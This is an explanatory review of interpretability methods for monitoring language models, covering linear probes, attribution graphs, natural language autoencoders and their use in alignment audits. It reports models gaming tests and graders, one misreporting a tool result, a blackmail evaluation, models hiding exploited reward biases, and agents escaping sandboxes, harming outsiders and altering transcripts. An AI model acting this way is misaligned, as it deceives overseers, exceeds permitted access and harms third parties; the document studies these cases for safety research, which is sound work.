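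It is less clear whether a probe can warn of a harmful action before the agent takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods, including probes on Llama-3.1-8B and directions for emotions in a scenario where Gemma 3 27B can resort to blackmail. A high reading may only reflect that the prompt describes a dangerous situation, whatever the agent does next. This is less of a problem for a monitor of user requests, because it should detect dangerous content in the prompt.

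### Sparse features and untrained neurons

The probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use all the numbers in an activation vector. A probe could instead use a few features from a sparse autoencoder, which would let people see what it responds to. There was also reason to hope that it would be more reliable, because a probe limited to features that correspond to clear concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

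In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether probes that use a sparse autoencoder's interpretable features generalize better than ordinary linear probes. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts that contained jailbreaks, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, while the sparse ones did worse on the new jailbreaks, where their advantage should have been greatest. One likely reason is that a feature with a clear label is often inactive on texts that fit the label. An ordinary probe can also use the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The result covers one task and the autoencoders available at the time, and the team became less confident that interpretable features should generalize better.

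Based on its work, the team later recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and trying more complex ones only when these fail (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025).

A fairly simple addition is to describe the monitoring task to the model in a prompt and train the probe on the activations that follow. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this prompted probing. It gives up part of the probe's computational advantage because the model has to do extra processing that its reply doesn't require.

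Using the model's own neurons as monitors takes even less work to set up. Shone and Dunlap had an AI agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a kind of harmful text, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and the words it promotes. This requires no labelled examples or detector training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. They could be useful when a company discovers a new kind of misuse and has not yet collected examples. Once the company has examples, a trained probe will usually be the better choice, and it needs almost no additional computation to run.

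## Toxic quotations: tracing which features make a probe fire

A harassment report may quote an abusive message and then continue in neutral language. For example, a language model might be given the text "The harassment report included:", followed by the quotation and "The platform", and predict "removed" as the next word. A graph traced from the logit for "removed" explains that prediction, but it can leave out the features that respond to the abuse, because they may not have affected the prediction. A probe used as a monitor could flag the passage, but its score doesn't show which features produced it.

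*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods to close this gap. Its technique, Concept-Targeted Attribution, builds an attribution graph that starts from a probe's score instead of a token's logit.

### From a logit to a probe's score

Leaving aside normalization, a logit is a dot product between the final residual stream and a direction that belongs to the token. To trace a concept, a researcher only has to use a different direction and stop at an earlier layer:

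ordinary target: logit of token y = u_y · x_final
concept target: S = θ · x(ℓ)

Here u_y is the token's direction, θ is the probe's direction, and x(ℓ) is the residual stream at the layer where the probe reads it. Edge weights and pruning work as they did for the Dallas prompt.

In the invented example below, the probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the direction for "removed" is (0, 0, 1).

| Feature | Activation | Writes, per unit | Adds to the probe's score | Adds to the logit for "removed" |
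|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Insult" | 4 | (0.5, 0, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| "Moderation" | 3 | (0, 0.1, 1) | 0.18 | 3 |

The "insult" feature supplies 90 percent of the probe's score, and the "moderation" feature supplies 88 percent of the logit. Pruning each graph to 80 percent of the influence therefore leaves only "insult" in the probe's graph and only "moderation" in the output's graph.

Palit and colleagues applied the method to four concepts in two small open models, using cross-layer transcoders. Each of their probes is the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token of each text. They used 5,000 examples per class and kept a fifth of them for testing.

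| Concept | What the probe separates | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and polite rewrites of them | Layer 22, 90.0% | Layer 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Favourable and unfavourable film reviews | Layer 21, 80.1% | Layer 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Questions that need several facts and questions that need one | Layer 15, 87.6% | Layer 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | Layer 14, 88.2% | Layer 1, 55.2% |

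The percentages are accuracies on the test examples. They come from a version of each probe that corrects for overlapping directions, but the graphs start from the uncorrected direction, so the accuracies don't apply exactly to the probes traced in the graphs.

The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, so the layer with the most accurate probe may only be carrying forward a concept that formed much earlier. Palit and colleagues therefore chose the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply, as long as accuracy there was close to its peak. They call this layer the belief point. The term is somewhat misleading for toxicity, because probes can detect it in early layers, long before its belief point at layer 22.

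### Removing one group of features at a time

For 50 prompts per concept, the researchers built one graph from the probe's score and another from the most likely next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the output's graph, or in both. The results for toxicity and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B follow.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Next tokens changed |
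|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity pattern is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. In the standard example, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. Neuropsychologists infer from this that the two functions are relatively independent. Palit and colleagues similarly conclude that language models use separate circuits to recognize a concept and to produce text.

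Truthfulness fits this conclusion less well. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Most of the score depended on features that also appeared in the output's graph.

Results for the other two concepts were mixed. The sentiment score fell from 28.3 to −12.1 with no change in the next tokens. The reasoning probe gave every test prompt a negative score, averaging −21.4, so it failed to detect the concept even before its features were removed. Removing them raised the average by only 5 points.

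In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the output's graph changed every next token for all four concepts, and removing those found only in the probe's graph changed none. The effects on the probes' scores were less consistent. The toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10 when the researchers removed the probe-only features, but it rose to 0.67 when they removed the shared ones. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40. The truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing. Removing its 11 or so probe-only features changed its score by only 0.001, while removing the output-only features changed it by 0.02.

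### Are recognition and writing separate?

The way features are selected makes part of the double dissociation almost inevitable. A probe-only feature has a large influence on the probe's score but too little influence on the output to survive pruning in the output's graph. Removing it should therefore change the score but seldom change the output.

In the invented example, removing "insult" lowers the probe's score by 90 percent and the logit by 12 percent, perhaps too little to displace "removed" as the most probable word. Removing "moderation" does nearly the reverse. This could be mistaken for a double dissociation, even though both features contribute to both quantities.

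Evidence against separation would appear in the shared group, which contains the features that matter in both graphs. In Gemma, this group had about 166 features for toxicity, compared with about 190 found only in the probe's graph, yet removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only features. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score more than three times as much as removing the probe-only features.

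The comparison also lacks a control that removes random features. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) includes one in its tests of GPT-2 Small on repeated text, where turning off the selected parts lowered the target's logit by 4.42, compared with 0.09 for random parts. The exclusive groups in Gemma partly serve as controls for each other, because removing about 190 probe-only features left every next token unchanged. But these features had little influence on the output to begin with, so random features of similar strength would be a fairer comparison.

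Features in layers after the probe's cannot change its score, so a fair output-only group should exclude them. Counting changed tokens also misses smaller effects, because a token's probability can fall a long way before another token becomes more likely.

Even a perfect double dissociation would not prove that a system has separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also arise in networks that spread their functions over many components. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated a related problem by disabling transistors one at a time in a simulated chip that ran three video games. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, but disabling certain others stopped only one, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors aren't specialized for that game; they perform simple operations, such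 as adding binary digits, that the game happens to need.

Two circuits can also have the same function even if they overlap little. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits in GPT-2 that each perfectly choose which of two names should complete a sentence. One has 1,158 connections and the other has 1,289, but they share only 96. The researchers searched for circuits with little overlap, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary search would find such different ones. It does show that a graph can reveal one mechanism sufficient for a task even though others exist.

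A stronger test would use prompts whose answer depends on the concept. The next word after a toxic sentence may have little to do with its toxicity, but a model asked whether the sentence is abusive needs that information to answer. If removing the probe-only features left the answer unchanged, that would be much better evidence for separation. Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggest that the answer could change, since adding a truth direction altered how LLaMA-2 labelled statements.

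In Gemma-2-2B, ablations can remove 60 percent of a toxicity probe's score without changing the model's next word, so a monitor's reading could fall sharply while the model's immediate behaviour stayed the same.

### What the probes respond to

The graphs are more useful for showing what a probe has learned. Palit and colleagues paired each toxic sentence with a polite version so that the probe could not rely on the topic. But the polite versions also lack the insults, and the graphs suggest that the probe mostly detects those words. Most of the signal comes from two features in the model's first layer. One is active on insults about a person's mental capacity, and the other reportedly on expletives and slurs. When either is active, the predicted gap between the probe's score and its threshold shifts by more than 17 points. Such a probe would probably react to abuse quoted in a harassment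 report much as it does to the original message.

The label of the second feature is doubtful, though. It also appeared in 87 of 100 graphs for film reviews, where it was about equally active on favourable and unfavourable reviews. Few film reviews contain slurs, so the feature must respond to something broader.

One of the most informative features for truthfulness is active on the names of cities and countries, but its activity alone cannot show whether a statement puts a city in the right country. Another, present in 49 of 100 graphs, seems to respond to proper names and academic institutions, and Palit and colleagues consider it specific to the dataset. Both are reasons to test the probe on other kinds of statements before trusting its 88 percent accuracy.

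Once researchers know about an unwanted input, they can try to remove it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) studied a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies. Some of the influential features activated on medical or academic terms, while others only detected "he" or female names. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) drew a similar circuit for a linear classifier on Pythia-70M, so tracing from a classifier predates Concept-Targeted Attribution. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) then showed that removing features for an unwanted attribute made biased classifiers more accurate in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

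The most informative features also recur across prompts. They appeared in 6 to 21 times as many of Palit and colleagues' graphs as a random feature did. The researchers interpret these features as a stable core shared by otherwise different circuits. Choosing features for how informative they are probably inflates these figures, because a feature that appears in only one graph out of a hundred can't do much to predict the scores of the rest.

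### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graphs

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the graphs can predict a probe's accuracy. They described each graph with 35 numbers, such as its density and how strongly its most active feature responds, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They then used a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the accuracy of the probe at that layer from these averages.

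The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91. A baseline using only the layer's average accuracy across concepts reached 0.08. Layers with accurate toxicity probes tended to have graphs in which a few strongly active features held most of the influence.

The baseline was weak partly because some concepts are easier to detect than others at every layer. Subtracting each concept's average accuracy makes the comparison fairer. When the researchers did this, the baseline rose to 0.59, but the graph-based prediction also rose, to 0.93, and remained better.

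The random split may also have made the task easier. The model could train on a concept's graphs at layer 15, for example, and then predict the accuracy at layer 16. From the middle layers onwards, graphs at neighbouring layers overlap by about 90 percent, so the model could often interpolate. Leaving a whole concept out of training avoids this. In Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 when the omitted concept was sentiment or reasoning, which is good evidence of a pattern that transfers. In Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Llama's overall correlation also fell from 0.81 to 0.34 after subtracting each concept's average, with a margin of error that included zero.

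The correlation between graph structure and probe accuracy is mainly useful as a clue to what distinguishes the layers where probes work well. Palit and colleagues suggest that graph structure could show, without a probe, how well a model represents a concept. But each of their graphs starts from a probe's direction, which comes from labelled examples. Anyone who has those examples can measure the probe's accuracy directly, with far less work than building thousands of graphs.

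### Classifiers that read graphs

The two methods can also work in the opposite order, with a classifier that takes attribution graphs as input. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find errors in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built a graph for each reasoning step, summarized it as a list of numbers and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step was correct.

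*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to programs written by Gemma-2-2B-it, building one graph per line of code. The table gives AUROCs for both studies. The baselines include the model's confidence in its output and measures of how its activations change from layer to layer.

| Study | Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
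| Zhao and colleagues | Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues | School mathematics problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| He and colleagues | Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| He and colleagues | Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | Not tested |
| He and colleagues | C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | Not tested |

The arithmetic result is the most impressive, but it may not depend mainly on the graph's connections. When Zhao and colleagues left out the measurements of the graph's shape, the AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Leaving out the activations and influence of individual features instead lowered it to 0.88.

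Researchers also used the graphs to correct errors. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model skipped an addition and wrote 7 × 14 = 98. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model added the 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. Similarly, He and colleagues corrected a faulty line in a search program by suppressing one feature. These are individual successes, so they don't show how often such repairs work.

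The labels create a more serious weakness in the code results. He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each line and told it that once a line violates the task's requirements, every later line counts as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, whatever they contain. Their graphs also cover more preceding text and will usually have more active features, the number of which is one of the classifier's inputs. The classifier could thus do well partly by estimating how far into the program a line is. Its AUROC on Python rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs became longer. He and colleagues attribute this to richer internal signals in harder tasks, but an effect of position would look the same. A baseline that used only the line number would help separate the two explanations.

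Neither classifier transferred well. The one trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on the school mathematics problems, and the one trained on Java scored 0.55 on Python. He and colleagues describe the signals as shared across programming languages, but their best result on a language absent from training was 0.62. A classifier trained on all three of Zhao and colleagues' tasks worked better. It came close to the specialized classifiers on arithmetic and the school mathematics problems, but on logical expressions it scored only 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the specialized one.

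In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that look up documents and give them to a model along with the question. Such systems often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. They built graphs for Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions, merging the features at each token into one node. Correct answers tended to have longer paths, more connections and influence spread over more tokens. A neural network trained on 500 graphs from each set was on average 11.53 percent more accurate at judging answers than the model was when asked whether its own answer was right. They tested no other baseline, so the study doesn't show whether a linear probe, or even the length of the answer, would have worked as well.

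Guo and colleagues then used the graphs to design an intervention. In early layers, they increased attention within the question and reduced attention to the retrieved documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. On 667 questions whose documents mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent. They had identified the problem on the same questions, so a new set would be a better test.

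So far, no graph shape appears to indicate success in general. Accurate toxicity probes had concentrated graphs, while correct answers to questions about documents had spread-out ones. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on instruction-following, programming and mathematics tasks, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs, and found that no single structural measure divided the cases into clearly separate groups.

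The computation required is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for routine checking, and He and colleagues say that building graphs may rule out real-time use on long programs. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler graph, with tokens as nodes and attention as edges, which requires no transcoder. The paper reports that its classifier detects hallucinations better than other leading methods and shows promise on datasets it was not trained on.

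## Audits of released models: what the tools have contributed

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran the model through its existing alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to misbehave. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with this case as an example of a problem that needed work on a model's internals.

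Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test recognition from Sonnet 4.5's activations to learn how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real, which more tests of the same kind could not have shown. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved roughly 8 percent of the time.

The team later made similar vectors for Claude Opus 4.6. They recorded the activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then took the difference at every layer. A strength of 1 means adding a vector as long as the average activation in the model's middle layer. The team mostly used strengths between −0.1 and 0.1, where the model's text generally stayed coherent. If the average activation had a length of 50, a strength of −0.1 would push each activation 5 units away from "this is a test".

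The increase to 8 percent is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended on recognizing that it was being tested. It does not estimate how often the model would misbehave with real users. The true rate in these scenarios could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed this recognition, but ordinary users seldom put a model in such scenarios. Steering can also damage a model's judgment in ways unrelated to the concept being steered, so the result is most informative when compared with a control that adds random vectors of the same length.

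### A second model that describes activations

Steering can reduce test recognition, but auditors also need to know when a model recognizes a test, which it may do without saying so. They could use a probe to look for this. Anthropic's 2026 audits also used the natural language autoencoders that found "rabbit" in the carrot couplet. Anthropic wanted a method that needs less expert interpretation than attribution graphs or sparse autoencoders.

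Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and produces a reconstructed vector ĥ. Training tries to minimize the squared distance between them:

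loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, but the score is based on reconstruction, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text.

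These starting summaries strongly affect what the autoencoder later writes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced them with entirely implausible statements when training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the usual version, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is correct.

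Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. If the text is about Korean history, for example, a description might refer to a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The researchers rely mainly on these claims and check them by other methods.

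Computation is another limitation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript at one layer requires generating about 5 million tokens.

### Test recognition that the model does not mention

To measure unspoken test recognition in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. A second language model judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Its judgments agreed with those of two researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

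The procedure flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, or 4 percent, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

The researchers had no direct record of what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect that belief. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Measured test recognition fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Steering towards test recognition raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. The steering result is less convincing, because adding a "test" direction to an activation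 could make its description mention tests regardless of what the model believes.

The percentages themselves mean little, because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

so about 5 percent of transcripts would count as "aware" by mistake. Sampling can also miss recognition that appears only briefly. If it showed at 1 percent of the tokens, 50 random tokens would miss it about 60 percent of the time.

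In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The procedure detected less recognition that this was a test than the model openly expressed. Sampling explains part of the shortfall, because the model mentions its suspicion only in a small part of a long response, which the sampled tokens can miss. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the mention often didn't refer to a test, so a low reading is weak evidence that a model believes a scenario is real.

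A simpler check is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against relying on this because the model might work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that linear probes might also detect unspoken recognition. Training such a probe would be hard to do with accurate labels, because researchers know which prompts are tests but not which ones the model recognized as tests. A probe could score well by learning only the style of benchmark questions.

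### A calculator that returned the wrong answer

During the audit of Opus 4.6, automated tests found cases in which the model ignored a tool's output. In one, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, even though its instructions were to report results accurately.

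The auditors asked where the 491 came from and whether the model was planning to deceive the user. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered but had not planned to deceive.

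They then used an attribution graph to check the first part of the explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended both to this early result and to the tool's output, which activated an "ends in 92" feature. It attended more to the early result and gave that as its answer.

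The graph is useful independent evidence because it does not depend on the wording of the descriptions. It explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it did not mention the 492. The conclusion about intent is based on finding no references to deception at earlier tokens, and the blackmail test shows that such an absence can be unreliable evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as an example of using descriptions to find a hypothesis and slower methods to test it.

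### From a Russian reply to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the reply was in Russian. The word "vodka" was apparently not the cause, since descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

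In five transcripts where the model switched languages, each time to a different one, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to give excessive weight to the idea that the user's first language was not English, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which prompts had been translated into English but responses had not. They searched the training data and found such examples.

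This is the most persuasive of the Opus 4.6 investigations, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check outside the model. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether those examples caused the behaviour. The investigation used descriptions throughout, so it provides no evidence for attribution graphs.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview raised a more serious concern. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros, but it used one and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and to the line as a trick to mislead that grader, but its visible text mentioned neither.

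To study similar behaviour in a controlled setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activation at the last token of the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the second half of the autoencoder to convert both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors to the original activation made odd answers much more common, while adding random vectors had less effect.

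This result supports the claim that the descriptions can capture something that affects the model's choice. But the behaviour depended on details such as the size of the stated reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The result also doesn't show that the description of Mythos Preview's motive was correct.

### Searching for a known hidden aim

An audit of a released model can rarely be checked against a known correct answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a model organism, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. It had been trained on invented research about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model had learned to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

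An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of a model's odd behaviours. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations succeeded in some runs without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help. They could reveal a concept such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected it to the other biases. The descriptions mainly helped agents find that connection and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

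The describing model began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its weights. It could have detected "chocolate" in an activation and added the link to reward models from its own weights. The resulting description would still give an auditor a useful lead, but it would not show that Haiku was representing its hidden aim at that moment, which a monitor would need to know. The layer also mattered, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

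### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, laboratories also had to explain cases in which models had harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. To look for others, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A search this large depends on methods that use little compute, and describing individual activations is practical only after the search has reduced the number of transcripts to examine.

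A separate incident occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

To find out why, the institute's researchers recreated the evaluation in simulation, studied what Mythos 5 did and wrote, and questioned it about the limits of its task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

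Reading the activations might help fill gaps in both kinds of evidence. The model's written justifications may not be its real reasons. Its answers to direct questions show what it can infer when someone raises the issue, but its reasoning during the attack may not have included that issue. A probe for "these people are real" could in principle detect whether that information was present in the activations at the time, though not whether the model used it.

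Lindsey lists both of Anthropic's assessments among the investigations that the company's interpretability team has invested in. He says such investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its context drove the decision.

Investigators may have no access to the model. Also in July, AI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

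The transcripts were also an imperfect record, since the agents had looked for ways to alter them and METR found small alterations in roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated. Henry sees this as a reason to read activations as well as text. But OpenAI said that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The most immediate failure was that nobody had switched on a text monitor, and better tools for reading activations would not have fixed that.

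### Graphs of what reasoning training changed

An audit often concerns what a new round of training changed. A full transcoder is inefficient for this because most of its features describe computation that was already there. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) train a transcoder only on the difference between two versions of a model. Their work was independent of any release audit and used open models from before and after they were trained to write out long reasoning.

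At each layer, they keep the older model's MLP and run a small transcoder T beside it:

MLP output of the new model ≈ MLP output of the old model + T(x)

Here x is the input to the MLP. The attention layers come from the new model, and only T changes during training. The table shows how often different versions disagree with the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the most probable next token.

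| Version | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Old model | 39.2% |
| New model with the old MLPs | 28.5% |
| With an adapter, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| With an adapter, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| With MLPs fine-tuned directly for the same purpose | 8.5% |

Ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features, so the difference is much easier to reproduce than a whole MLP. The adapters also matched the new model's internal activations better than the two versions without adapters did. When Hu and colleagues replaced only some layers, the outputs were always closer to the new model's than when they replaced all of them, which suggests that later layers were not compensating for errors in earlier ones.

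A language model sorted the features into groups. About 48 percent looked like ordinary language features, 37 percent concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9 percent were clearly about reasoning. Removing each group had the following effects, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Features removed | Accuracy | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 7,216 |
| Reasoning | 52.3% | 2,794 |
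| Mathematics, science and code | 53.5% | 6,030 |
| Ordinary language | 52.5% | 4,976 |

The small reasoning group therefore had by far the largest effect on the length of the model's reasoning, while accuracy depended on all three groups. Reasoning training seems to have changed more than that length.

Hu and colleagues also built attribution graphs for hesitation words such as "wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering an answer. They used the graphs to identify about 5,600 features, 2.5 percent of the total. Much of the computation behind the hesitation came from the old model. Removing these features from the adapter shortened responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses but slightly reduced its accuracy.

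That last test matters most because it shows that the finding holds outside the substitute network. A company with checkpoints from before and after a round of training could use the same approach to look for unwanted changes. However, the adapters cover only MLPs, so they would miss changes that training made to attention. Researchers also cannot tell from a feature whether training added a new computation or slightly changed the direction of an existing one's output.

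### Why two teams changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Near-complete understanding still seemed far away, while partial understanding had already produced useful results, including the steering of Sonnet 4.5. Henry quotes another reason the team gave, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long reasoning.

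The team also criticized how it had measured its own progress. It spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that this work revealed little about what the autoencoders were good for, since nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more by testing them on tasks, for example by checking whether their features made better probes for harmful requests. It now recommends choosing measurable tasks where success would count as progress on a real safety problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes these as testable tasks on today's models.

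Anthropic's team reported a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on explaining models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. His reasons include the growth in unwritten reasoning and the need to investigate incidents. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

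Some of this work uses simpler tools than attribution graphs, such as the Jacobian lens, which lists words for the concepts represented at an intermediate layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another set. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one fixed matrix per layer, so applying it takes far less computation than writing a description of each activation.

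Some positions give very noisy matrices, which spoil the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version called the J++ lens that groups similar activations, then fits a matrix and learns a weight for each group. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

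### The case for continuing to take models apart

The Google DeepMind team accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and does not argue that it should stop. Some readers still thought the new approach gave up too much. One argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are hard to predict. Newton could not have justified his work by forecasting its applications over the next ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

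*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge every method against simple tests of a model's outputs, they will keep the methods that improve a score, even if those methods explain little. The post also argues that natural language autoencoders fail because they can describe thoughts the model didn't have, and because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

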